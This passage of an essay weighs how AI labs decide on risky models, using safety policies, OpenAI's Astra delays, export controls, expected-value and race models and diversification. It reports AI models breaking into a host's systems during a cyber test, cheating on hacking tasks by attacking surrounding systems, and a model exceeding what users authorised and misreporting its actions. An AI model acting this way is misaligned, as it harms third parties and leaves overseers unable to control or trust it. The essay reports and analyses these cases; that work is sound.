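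*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the person who led the policy's rewrite, defends the move away from hard commitments and points out that Anthropic could always revise the old ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that people had relied on those promises when making important decisions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, sides with Anthropic, with reservations, arguing that admitting a constraint is better than keeping a commitment the company wouldn't honour. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Both sides have a point, but the episode shows that a company can move its own limit when keeping it becomes difficult, which is when the limit matters.

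All three frameworks also apply later than a funder's review. HHS reviewed an experiment before paying for it. AI companies mostly test a model that already exists, because they can't reliably predict what training will produce. By the time they test it, they have spent the money, their staff know how to build it again, and customers may be waiting.

### What happened when OpenAI reached its own limit

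OpenAI's framework faced its first serious test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it responded by pausing part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. On August 7, it concluded that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. It kept its largest planned training run on hold and added monitoring that used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

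OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed the rating. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI had restarted the large training run four days before publication, and it released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days after publication.

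So the limit did slow OpenAI down, at a considerable loss to the company. But OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra, and it already had a Critical model while it was still working out what such a model required. The 2025 framework contained no safeguards standard for Critical models, and OpenAI was rewriting the document in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was therefore drafting safety rules for work already under way, which a funder would hesitate to let an applicant do.

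The safeguards had improved. OpenAI gave models impossible or very hard hacking tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding systems. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat in 56% of these tests, and Astra tried in none. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one attempt in twelve, so OpenAI added separate filters and monitoring.

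Four weeks later, on September 28, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new version "didn't quite meet the bar", Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within what users had authorised and at reporting what it had done.

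These failings concern misalignment rather than misuse, and OpenAI had not published a numerical threshold for the standard the model failed to meet. Jain's mention of balance also suggests that the company weighed benefits against drawbacks more than it applied a fixed limit. Still, OpenAI gave up a release of its main product a few weeks before it was due, and it had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before.

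In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, scientists welcomed the decision but disliked how OpenAI had reached it. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight, so that such choices don't rest on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but said OpenAI's information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

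### A limit from outside

The US government had stopped two models that June without their developer's agreement. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use its Mythos or Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export controls. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

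The government did not publish its letter. Anthropic said officials were worried about reported ways to bypass the models' protections against misuse, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

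Over the next three weeks the government went through the funders' three outcomes in reverse order. It first blocked the models, then authorised their release to specific trusted partners, and lifted the controls on June 30. In the meantime it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners at first. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that customers needed government clearance before they could use it.

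One advantage of an outside limit is that the developer can't relax it for commercial reasons. But while HHS had published eight criteria and reviewed projects before they started, Commerce acted after Anthropic had released Fable widely, and gave other labs no public standard to apply to their own plans. A lab deciding what to build next could learn from the episode that the government might stop a model, but not which capability or safeguard would determine whether it did.

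### Restricted access as the middle outcome

An AI company comes closest to "proceed with safeguards" when it releases a dangerous capability only to vetted users. OpenAI's framework lists this as one of the acceptable protections, on the grounds that these users won't use the model to cause severe harm.

OpenAI gives different groups of users different cybersecurity abilities in Astra. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* quotes OpenAI as saying that the public version helps defenders review and patch code but refuses to write working demonstrations of an attack. A small group of testers got the advanced abilities first, followed by members of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work. OpenAI also makes the model refuse more requests from accounts it considers high-risk. Anthropic makes a similar division between models. It released Claude Fable 5.1 on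 the same day that it reserved the related Mythos 5.1 for selected organisations, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026).

Anthropic uses filters to block dangerous biology requests, but exempts trusted users whose legitimate work the filters would obstruct. OpenAI reviews organisations that want GPT-Rosalind, its life-science model, for the same purpose. Knowing who is asking helps because a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may ask much the same question about a toxin.

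The arrangement is weaker than a condition on a research grant, because HHS dealt with named scientists in one building, while an AI company deals with accounts that people can share, sell or steal. Anthropic's trouble with nationality shows how little a company may know about its users until it vets them. Vetting also doesn't stop anyone from using a stolen copy of the model, so the frameworks treat protection against theft separately. And it burdens honest people. OpenAI warned that its checks on Astra would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, and a good researcher without a well-known employer will probably find it harder to pass a review.

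### The three projects under a limit

Suppose the invented lab refuses any project whose chance of catastrophe is above 0.001. The protein model and the security tool pass. The general agent, at 0.004, fails despite having the highest score.

The lab could then redesign the agent instead of dropping it. Suppose that offering it only to vetted users halves the benefit, from 60 to 30, and cuts the chance of catastrophe to 0.0008. The expected loss falls from 40 to 8, and the score becomes 30 − 5 − 8 = 17, compared with 15 for the unrestricted version. Without the limit, the lab might never have looked for this version, because a score of 15 already looked good.

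The result depends on how well vetting works. If vetting cut the risk only to 0.001, the restricted agent would score 15, the same as the open one. To allow for error in the lab's estimates, the last two columns below use the average probability from the earlier example, which is about 2.1 times the estimate.

| Project | Chance of catastrophe | Score | Within the limit? | Average chance, allowing for error | Within the limit? |
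|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein model | 0.0002 | 2.8 | Yes | 0.0004 | Yes |
| Security tool | 0.0003 | 4.5 | Yes | 0.0006 | Yes |
| General agent, open | 0.004 | 15 | No | 0.0083 | No |
| General agent, vetted users | 0.0008 | 17 | Yes | 0.0017 | No |

The restricted agent exceeds the limit once we allow for error, even though its score is still positive, at about 8. A lab therefore has to decide in advance whether its limit applies to its best guess or to the average. If it waits until it has a project it likes, it will be tempted to pick whichever figure lets the project pass.

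### When a limit is better than a score

The best argument for a limit is that the people who estimate a project's benefit usually want to build it and can easily inflate the estimate. If the lab's managers learned that the open agent's risk was twice what they had thought, its score would fall to −25. They could restore it to 15 by raising their estimate of the agent's benefit from 60 to 100, and nobody could prove them wrong. Under a limit, a higher benefit estimate could not make up for too much risk, so they would have to argue about the risk itself, ideally with people who gain nothing from the project.

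Labs can still nudge an estimated probability down from 0.0012 to 0.0009 to meet a risk limit. Capability thresholds help because a browser attack that a model has just carried out is harder to explain away than a small decimal is to adjust. But thresholds don't remove discretion, since OpenAI's threshold decisions rest partly on what it calls "holistic judgment".

A limit can also protect people who never agreed to take the risk. In an expected-value score, a large gain for a lab's customers can outweigh a small chance of death for strangers. Many people think that is unfair even when the total is positive, much as they would object to a factory that made excellent medicine but poisoned a river. This argument is stronger because a catastrophe can't be reversed, so the lab would have no chance to compensate anyone or learn from the mistake.

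Supporters of scoring can reply that refusing a project also harms people who had no say. If the open agent were worth 600 instead of 60, perhaps because it sped up the search for cancer treatments, its score would be 555, and the limit would still stop it. The patients who died waiting would be as real as the victims of a catastrophe, though harder to identify. The limit is also arbitrary, because it allows a project with a risk of 0.00099 and stops one with a risk of 0.00101, even though the difference is unimportant.

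This objection is strongest against a flat ban and much weaker against a limit that sends a project back for redesign, as HHS could do and the lab did with its agent. When no redesign brings the risk down and the benefit really is enormous, a limit can block a project that should go ahead. A lab might reasonably accept that, because it will rarely be able to tell whether a benefit is really enormous or just overestimated. It would be sensible to let someone outside the lab grant exceptions.

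Limits can also fail because they apply to one project at a time, which lets many small risks add up to a large one. Ten projects with a risk of 0.0009 each would all pass, but together they would have about a 0.009 chance of causing a catastrophe, more than twice that of the agent the lab refused. A lab could also split one dangerous system into five parts and get each approved. The invented lab already has this problem. Its protein model, security tool and restricted agent all pass, but their combined risk is 0.0013.

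The lab could instead apply the limit of 0.001 to its whole programme. The best combination within that limit is the restricted agent and the protein model, which together score 19.8 and use up the whole limit. This leaves out the security tool, even though it might help defend against the kind of attack that makes the agent dangerous. A cap on the total handles small risks better than separate limits do, but adding up the risks doesn't account for one project reducing the danger from another.

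## Building in stages, waiting, and competing with rivals

Scores and limits help a lab decide with what it knows today, but often it could know more in a few months. That matters most when the next step can't be undone. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied this problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). People who leave a natural area wild this year can still build on it next year, but they can't make it wild again after building. Arrow and Fisher showed that a planner who expects to learn more should develop less now than a simple comparison of expected benefits suggests, even if the planner doesn't mind risk.

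Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They treat an investment opportunity as a real option, meaning the right but not the obligation to take a costly step later. In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now, but next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and stay there. With interest at 10%, building now is worth $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth about $773, so the firm should wait even though building now would be profitable.

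Waiting would have no value if the firm could sell the factory for what it paid, or if it would build at either price. A lab should likewise ask whether any result of a safety test would change its plans, because if none would, the test only delays the work.

Research funders use this idea when they pay in stages. For example, NIH's UG3/UH3 grants pay for a short first stage with agreed milestones, and NIH staff check whether the team has met them before releasing money for the second stage. Drug developers similarly test a new drug on a few dozen people before giving it to thousands. It helps to write the milestones before work begins, because a team that has worked on a project for two years can usually find a reason to continue.

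An AI lab can also work in stages, from small training runs to a full-size model, then a trial with a few users and a wide release. If the lab hosts the model on its own computers, it keeps much of its ability to reverse course after release, as Anthropic showed when it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It gives up that ability if it releases the model's weights. A lab should therefore want stronger evidence of safety before an open-weight release than before a hosted one, even if its best estimate of the risk is the same.

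### Testing the general agent first

The invented lab estimates that its general agent has a 0.004 chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose this is an average of two possibilities. The agent is probably fairly safe, with a chance of 0.001, but there is a 3 in 19 probability that the chance is 0.02. A test would show which is true, but it would cost $1 billion and the delay would lose another $6 billion in benefits. The values below are also in billions of dollars.

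| Decision | Value if the chance is 0.001 | Value if the chance is 0.02 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 45 | −145 | 15 |
| Test, and stop if the agent is dangerous | 38 | −1 | 31.8 |
| Test, but release it anyway | 38 | −152 | 8 |

Testing more than doubles the expected value, and it remains worthwhile as long as the loss from delay is below 26. The gain comes entirely from the lab's willingness to stop, so a lab that tests the agent and then releases it whatever the results does worse than one that never tests.

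The table assumes that the lab can run the test before it spends 5 on building the agent. AI companies mostly have to test a finished model, so the lab would lose the 5 if the agent proved dangerous. That lowers the expected value only to about 31.1, because the catastrophe comes from releasing the agent and is a far larger loss than the 5 spent on building it.

Real tests also miss some dangerous agents. If the test never raised a false alarm, it would still be worth running as long as it caught at least about 30% of them. This low threshold depends on the lab having no better way to find out whether an agent is dangerous.

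### Learning by waiting or by use

Economists who have modelled the spread of AI disagree about how people learn of its harms. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn over time. In their model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that makes output grow faster. The new technology may have disastrous uses, and if a disaster happens, some industries that have switched can't switch back. Each year without a disaster is evidence that one is less likely, however many industries use the technology. Society can therefore learn while it waits, and should start with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage.

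In their illustration, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half the industries can't switch back to the old technology. By their formula, the chance that a disaster is still coming falls to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to 3% after 40. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

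There are two reasons to spread a better technology more slowly. The damage it could do grows along with its abilities. Also, when output grows quickly, more of the benefit lies far in the future, so a few years' delay gives up only a small part of it.

Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might speed up learning, and Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much this matters. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 30% chance that it also does harm of 4 in each. Using it for one period then loses 0.2 on average. But if the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful, and people can then give it up, it is worth trying, because they lose an average of 0.2 at first and have a 70% chance of gaining 1 later, for an expected total gain of 0.5. If they can't give it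 up, they lose an average of 0.2 in each period and are better off not adopting it.

Gans considers the case where adoption is irreversible and only use reveals harm. A planner who already thought the technology worthwhile should then restrict some of its use, according to Gans, while one with mild doubts should allow a little use to learn whether it is harmful.

Gans thinks that learning in a laboratory suits products that behave the same way outside it, but works less well when harm depends on how people respond. A social media algorithm, for example, may look harmless in a short test but change behaviour once it spreads. Understanding AI misuse involves learning both in the laboratory and from actual use. OpenAI could test whether Astra was able to break into a browser before releasing it, but no laboratory test shows how many criminals will try to misuse a model, or what methods they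 will think of.

For the general agent, learning from use can be better than testing first. Suppose the lab skips the test and offers the agent as a hosted service. After a tenth of the total benefit and risk has occurred, the lab learns whether the agent is dangerous and withdraws it if so. The expected value is 34.9, slightly better than the 31.8 from testing. If the danger became clear only after a quarter of the risk had occurred, testing would be better. With an open-weight release, the lab couldn't act on what it learned, and the expected value would be 15 again.

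This kind of trial also depends on small warnings coming before a catastrophe. Fraud or clumsy cyberattacks might provide them, but a user might design a pathogen without anyone noticing.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator either allow a release or first require a test on a limited group of users. After a test, the regulator uses the results to decide whether the developer may release the system widely or must withdraw it. They prefer this to taxing harm. A developer that expects little harm also expects to pay little tax, so the tax won't make it careful enough. The regulator could correct for this if it knew how much harm the developer expected, but the developer would gain by pretending to expect more than it did.

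Financial regulators in many countries already run such trials for new products. Guerreiro and colleagues write that people used to find it implausible that AI firms would restrict a release to learn about its risks, and they cite Anthropic's limited release of Mythos as evidence that firms will. But the first users of Mythos were companies that maintain important software and had every reason to use the model well, so the trial could show what the model was capable of but not how criminals would use it.

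Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, starts from the observation that AI companies have long quiet periods, bursts of small changes and an occasional big release. In his model, a firm can make a cheap, reversible "patch", such as a price change or extra fine-tuning, or a costly, harder-to-reverse "pivot", such as a new base model. He predicts that firms publish less about performance and safety just before a major release. If he is right, outsiders get the least information just before the decision that is hardest to undo. His model covers a firm's reputation and profits, so a lab can't use it to decide how much danger to accept.

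### When a rival may release first

So far, no rival has released anything while the invented lab waits. Suppose instead that there is an 80% chance that a rival releases an equivalent, untested agent during the delay. That release is worth 15 to society, the same as if the lab had released its own agent at once, and subtracting 1 for the test leaves 14. The expected value of testing is now 0.2 × 31.8 + 0.8 × 14, or about 17.6, so the gain over building at once falls from 16.8 to about 2.6. Testing is still worthwhile, and would be until the chance of a rival's release reached about 94%.

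The calculation measures the lab's counterfactual effect, which is how much its decision changes what would otherwise have happened. A lab can't claim credit for preventing a danger if someone else creates the same danger a month later.

Labs often use a stronger version of this argument, in which the rival is also more careless. If the rival's agent had twice the chance of causing a catastrophe, its release would be worth −25. Testing would then have an expected value of about −14, far worse than releasing immediately.

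But this is true only if being first keeps the rival's agent off the market. If the rival releases its agent anyway, the danger from that agent exists whatever the lab does, and hurrying adds the danger from the lab's own. I know of little evidence that AI labs stop building a capability because another lab built it first. They are more likely to copy it, so an early release may even lead the careless rival to release its agent sooner.

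### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter anyone

David Tan, a finance researcher, argues that competition can push both sides to release a system that each expects to make it worse off. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes two players racing to release artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all the mental work people do. Let *V* be the value of a safe AGI, *π* the chance that it is safe, *I* the cost of releasing it, and *D* the loss that each player suffers in a catastrophe. The player who comes second gets a share *S* of the prize. Their expected payoffs are:

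leader = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so a player choosing between leading and following can ignore it. The player will prefer to lead whenever *V* is greater than *I* ÷ [(1 − 2*S*)*π*].

Suppose release costs 5 and is 90% likely to be safe. If it is safe, the winner takes a prize worth 10, and if it causes a catastrophe, each player loses 100. The leader's expected payoff is 9 − 10 − 5 = −6, and the follower's is −10. Both would therefore rather lead than follow, even though the leader's expected payoff is negative.

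A player does better by leading than by following once the prize is worth more than 5.6, but the leader expects to gain only if it is worth more than 16.7. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". The two players together expect to gain only if the prize is worth more than 27.8. If each player lost 200 in a catastrophe, leading would still be better than following above 5.6, but the leader would need a prize of more than 27.8 to expect a gain. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range in which players release at a loss.

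Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to hold back. In the AGI race, a player who waits can still be harmed by the other's mistake. The pressure to race is even stronger if each player thinks it is the safer one, since being first then seems to protect everybody. Tan also doubts that a smaller disaster would slow the race, unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

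Tan suggests two ways to change them. One is for a regulator to require a large deposit from developers, and to keep the money if they release a system without an independent safety certificate. To remove the problem completely, the deposit would have to be twice the loss each player faces, or 200 in the example. He accepts that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still help, especially against disasters that people survive.

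The other remedy is to share the prize. If the loser in the example got 40% of it, neither player would want to lead until the prize was worth 27.8, the point at which the two together gain. If they split it equally, neither would ever race just to avoid coming second.

Tan also considers letting each side check the other's progress. This would calm the race while both were far from finishing, because each could see that it had time. Near the end, though, a player who learned that its rival was about to win might rush out an unsafe system, so Tan recommends combining checks with prize-sharing.

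The argument depends on the winner taking nearly everything. Tan expects AGI to give its owner lasting dominance, partly because the AGI could improve itself. The argument also depends on each player being sure that the other will release if it doesn't. In the example, each player gets 0 if both wait, and one who releases while the other waits gets −6. A player who trusted the other to wait would therefore have no reason to release first.

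### When restraint can last

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets *A*, the second gets *B*, and both lose *c* if either accelerates. A careful country has a chance *x*, below one half, of beating an accelerating one. Accelerating against a careful rival therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

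Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25, so that a country gains 20 by accelerating. If the shared cost is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best to accelerate regardless of what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. If the shared cost is 30, each does best to be careful as long as the other is. So a large enough catastrophe can deter them from accelerating, contrary to Tan's result.

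Racing is also stable, however. Once one country accelerates, both suffer the loss of 30 whatever the other does, so the other might as well accelerate. The loss cancels out for the same reason in Tan's model. Tan replies to Abraham and colleagues that they model the choice before a race begins, whereas he models a race already under way. The two results are compatible, and the practical disagreement is about whether anyone can still persuade each racer that the others will stop.

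*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, estimates how likely a catastrophe must be for a side to do better by holding back when its rival does too. If neither side builds, nothing changes. If one side builds alone, it either wins or causes a catastrophe. It should therefore hold back when the chance of catastrophe is above *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the loss from catastrophe. The threshold is 10% if the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

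*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) similarly calls the race between states a trust dilemma. Inspection is more useful in a trust dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side wants to hold back if it is confident that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country would accelerate even if it could see that its rival was being careful.

When Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose repeatedly, they find that restraint is easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. Restraint gets harder as AGI gets closer, which is consistent with Tan's worry about a final sprint. Labs that want an agreement therefore have a reason to make it early, before they know who is ahead.

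### How long a lead lasts

A lab that delays needs to know how soon others will catch up. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. Its 2024 study found gaps of 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. A general average may therefore be a poor guide to the gap for one dangerous capability.

As a rough illustration, suppose rivals take three months on average to match the invented lab's agent and are equally likely to do so on any day. The table keeps the loss from delay at 6, although a longer test would increase it.

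| Length of test | Chance that a rival releases first | Gain from testing |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 14% | 14.3 |
| Six weeks | 37% | 10.2 |
| 90 days | 63% | 5.6 |

The chance would take almost five months to reach the 80% used earlier, so a leading lab has time for a short test even if nobody else waits. But other companies with closed models may be closer behind than the open-weight developers, which would leave less time. An open-weight rival also limits the benefit of hosting a model, because withdrawing it does little once anyone can download an equally dangerous one.

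So far, short leads are also evidence against Tan's winner-takes-all assumption. Several companies sell leading models, and coming first has not shut the others out. That could change if AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly, because a lead of a few weeks might then grow instead of shrinking.

### Proposals to slow down together

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow that process with laws that would set the pace of development and limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI, but he rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Parekh's *AI* (2026) reports that he proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has started on its own with a 14-day wait, and has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks.

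The 14-day rule is a commitment not to use a new leading model during that time for research on improving future models' capabilities. It doesn't delay the model's release. Häggström (2026), who quotes the commitment in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it hopelessly small. He supposes that AI might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level once it starts improving itself, in which case the waits would add only 84 days.

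These delays by Anthropic, which put off training, and OpenAI, which held back a release, partly contradict Tan, because a lab in the race he describes would not wait at all. But the delays have been short, as one would expect from companies that will slow down only while they can do so without losing their position. A wait of 60 to 90 days could use up most of a three-month lead, which may be why Amodei wants the law to require it of everyone.

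The invented lab gains more from waiting if its rivals wait too. If rivals have an 80% chance of releasing first, testing gains the lab 2.6. If they all agree to wait, the gain returns to 16.8. The agreement would have to include every rival close enough to matter, and an American law wouldn't bind a Chinese lab.

This is Lifland's main objection in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Whether Amodei's shorter waits are enough depends on what labs need to learn. Two weeks may be enough to test for a known hacking skill, but probably not to solve misalignment.

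In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose milestones instead of a fixed wait. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that labs would have to show that their safeguards work before each step up. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This is much like a phased grant for the whole industry, with the advantage that a lab can't pass just by waiting.

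An industry-wide limit needs a milestone that everyone can measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested perplexity, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower perplexity means better predictions.

A limit on perplexity alone could miss dangerous abilities. A model might gain hacking skills like Mythos Preview's from training in coding without getting much better at predicting ordinary text. Labs that had reached the limit could do more of that kind of training. Perplexity might still help as one of several measures, including direct tests of dangerous abilities.

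Labs will have to believe one another's results, whatever they measure. Amodei's plan includes outside evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could give rivals the assurance that Abraham and colleagues' model requires. But if they reported that one lab was about to finish, they could also set off the final sprint that Tan fears, and none of these plans promises the losing labs a share of the prize.

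## Spreading a budget over several systems

Scores, limits and tests mostly apply to one project at a time, but a lab also has to choose a set of projects. Funders usually diversify by spreading a budget over projects whose outcomes don't all depend on the same thing.

Diversifying makes the overall result more predictable. If a funder splits its money equally among *n* independent projects, and the return per dollar on each has a standard deviation of *σ*, then:

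standard deviation of the return on the whole budget = *σ* ÷ √*n*

The invented lab's earlier projects returned 6 per dollar on average, with a standard deviation of 4. Spreading a budget over four such projects would reduce the standard deviation of the return to 2, and spreading it over sixteen would reduce it to 1. The average return would still be 6, so the reduced variation matters most to a lab that one expensive failure could bankrupt. Society can absorb a failed product much more easily than such a lab can.

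When several projects aim at the same goal and one success is enough, spreading also makes success more likely. If each attempt fails with probability *q*, independently of the others, then:

chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds = 1 − *q*ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 40% chance of success, three attempts have a 78% chance of at least one success, and five have a 92% chance.

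### Parallel attempts at one goal

The economist Richard Nelson studied parallel attempts while at RAND, a research organisation that was advising the US Air Force on how to develop weapons. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reworks an example from Nelson's 1961 paper on the subject. In the example, the Air Force wants a new fighter but can't tell which design is best. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The design has a 40% chance of proving good, in which case finishing it costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it costs $100 million and takes 50 months.

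| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

Two prototypes are cheaper and faster than one, because the second makes it less likely that the Air Force has to finish a bad design. Nelson put the cost of delay at $1 million a month. At that figure, building three at once is the best plan. Scherer added the last row. Building prototypes one after another is the cheapest plan in the table, and would be the best if delay cost less than about $500,000 a month. In other calculations, Scherer found that splitting attempts into two rounds was considerably more profitable than making them all at once, but that further rounds added little.

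Working in rounds also lowers an AI lab's risk of theft and misuse, because a lab that stops after its first success builds fewer spare models. An air force can store a spare fighter jet, but someone could steal or misuse a spare model with dangerous abilities.

In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) thought the Air Force had most reason to try several designs when it wanted a large advance, didn't know which approach was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. Small training runs often meet these conditions, but full-size models usually don't. Uncertainty about the best approach can last for years. The United States began with five methods of making material for the atomic bomb, and according to Scherer, the apparent ranking of those methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943.

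### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to get covid-19 vaccines developed and manufactured quickly. General Gustave Perna told the Senate that the team wanted two candidates on each of four platforms, or basic methods of making a vaccine (*Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response*, 2021). If one platform proved unsafe, ineffective or hard to manufacture, the others might still work. The government also paid companies to prepare factories before anyone knew which vaccines would succeed.

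Six vaccine candidates went ahead. *COVID-19 Vaccine in Pregnant and Lactating Women* lists two that used mRNA, two that used a modified virus, and two made from proteins. By February 2021, regulators had authorised both mRNA vaccines, from Pfizer and Moderna, which were nearly 95% effective in trials. They authorised Janssen's viral vaccine that month. *COVID-19 Vaccines in Children* reports that they paused it two months later over a blood-clotting disorder and eventually restricted its use. Novavax's protein vaccine arrived later. *Gender Differences in Response to COVID-19 Infection and Vaccination* does not include the other two, from AstraZeneca and from Sanofi and GSK, in its list of US-approved vaccines.

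During 2020, a group of economists modelled how many candidates a country should pay for. In the model, which Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) describe in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, a vaccine succeeds only if there is no serious problem at any of four levels: the virus itself, the platform, the particular type within that platform, and the individual candidate. For a candidate in final trials on an established platform, they assumed:

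chance of success = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.288

With these numbers, two candidates of the same type have a 43% chance of at least one success, and two from different established platforms have a 48% chance. The difference grows as a country adds more candidates. No number of candidates of one type can raise the chance above 58%, because a problem with the virus, platform or type would stop them all. Spreading them over many platforms raises this limit to almost 90%, but no higher, because some problems with the virus would defeat every vaccine.

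Ahuja and colleagues write that diversification "has so far not been critical", since many vaccine candidates worked. They say this may have been luck, or they may have underestimated the chance of success or how correlated the candidates' outcomes were. But they had given mRNA, which had never produced an approved vaccine, lower odds than the established platforms. A government that used those odds to fund only the likeliest platforms would have missed the first two vaccines that US regulators authorised. This is a good reason to spread money when nobody can rank the options reliably, though it is only one case.

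### Why spreading doesn't reduce the risk of catastrophe

A vaccine programme needs only one success, but a catastrophe takes only one failure. If *n* independent systems each have a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, then:

chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The formula is the same as the one for parallel attempts, but the event is now a disaster. Ten systems with a risk of 0.0004 each have a 0.399% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. The invented lab's general agent has a 0.4% chance, so replacing it with these ten systems would barely reduce the risk. If one system caused a catastrophe, the other nine could not make up for it, because the harm would be 10,000 and the agent's entire benefit is 60.

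Splitting a system helps only if the parts together are less dangerous than the whole. If each of the ten parts had a risk of 0.01%, the total would fall to about 0.1%, but if each had a risk of 0.06%, it would rise to 0.6%. The parts might be safer if the agent's danger came from combining abilities, such as knowing biology and ordering laboratory supplies. But users may be able to reconnect the parts, and the lab would have ten sets of model weights to protect from theft.

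Suppose the lab could find ten projects as good as its security tool. Together they would cost 5, the same as the agent, and bring a benefit of 80. Their combined risk would be 0.003, which gives an expected loss of 30. Their score would be 45, three times the agent's, because they offer more benefit and less risk for the same money. Their combined risk would still be three times the limit of 0.001 that the lab considered for its whole programme.

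### What happens when systems share a flaw

These calculations treat the ten systems as independent, but labs often fine-tune several products from one base model. A weakness in the base, such as a way around its refusals, can then appear in all of them. In each row below, every system has a 0.04% chance of causing a catastrophe. In the middle row, three-quarters of that chance comes from a flaw in the shared base.

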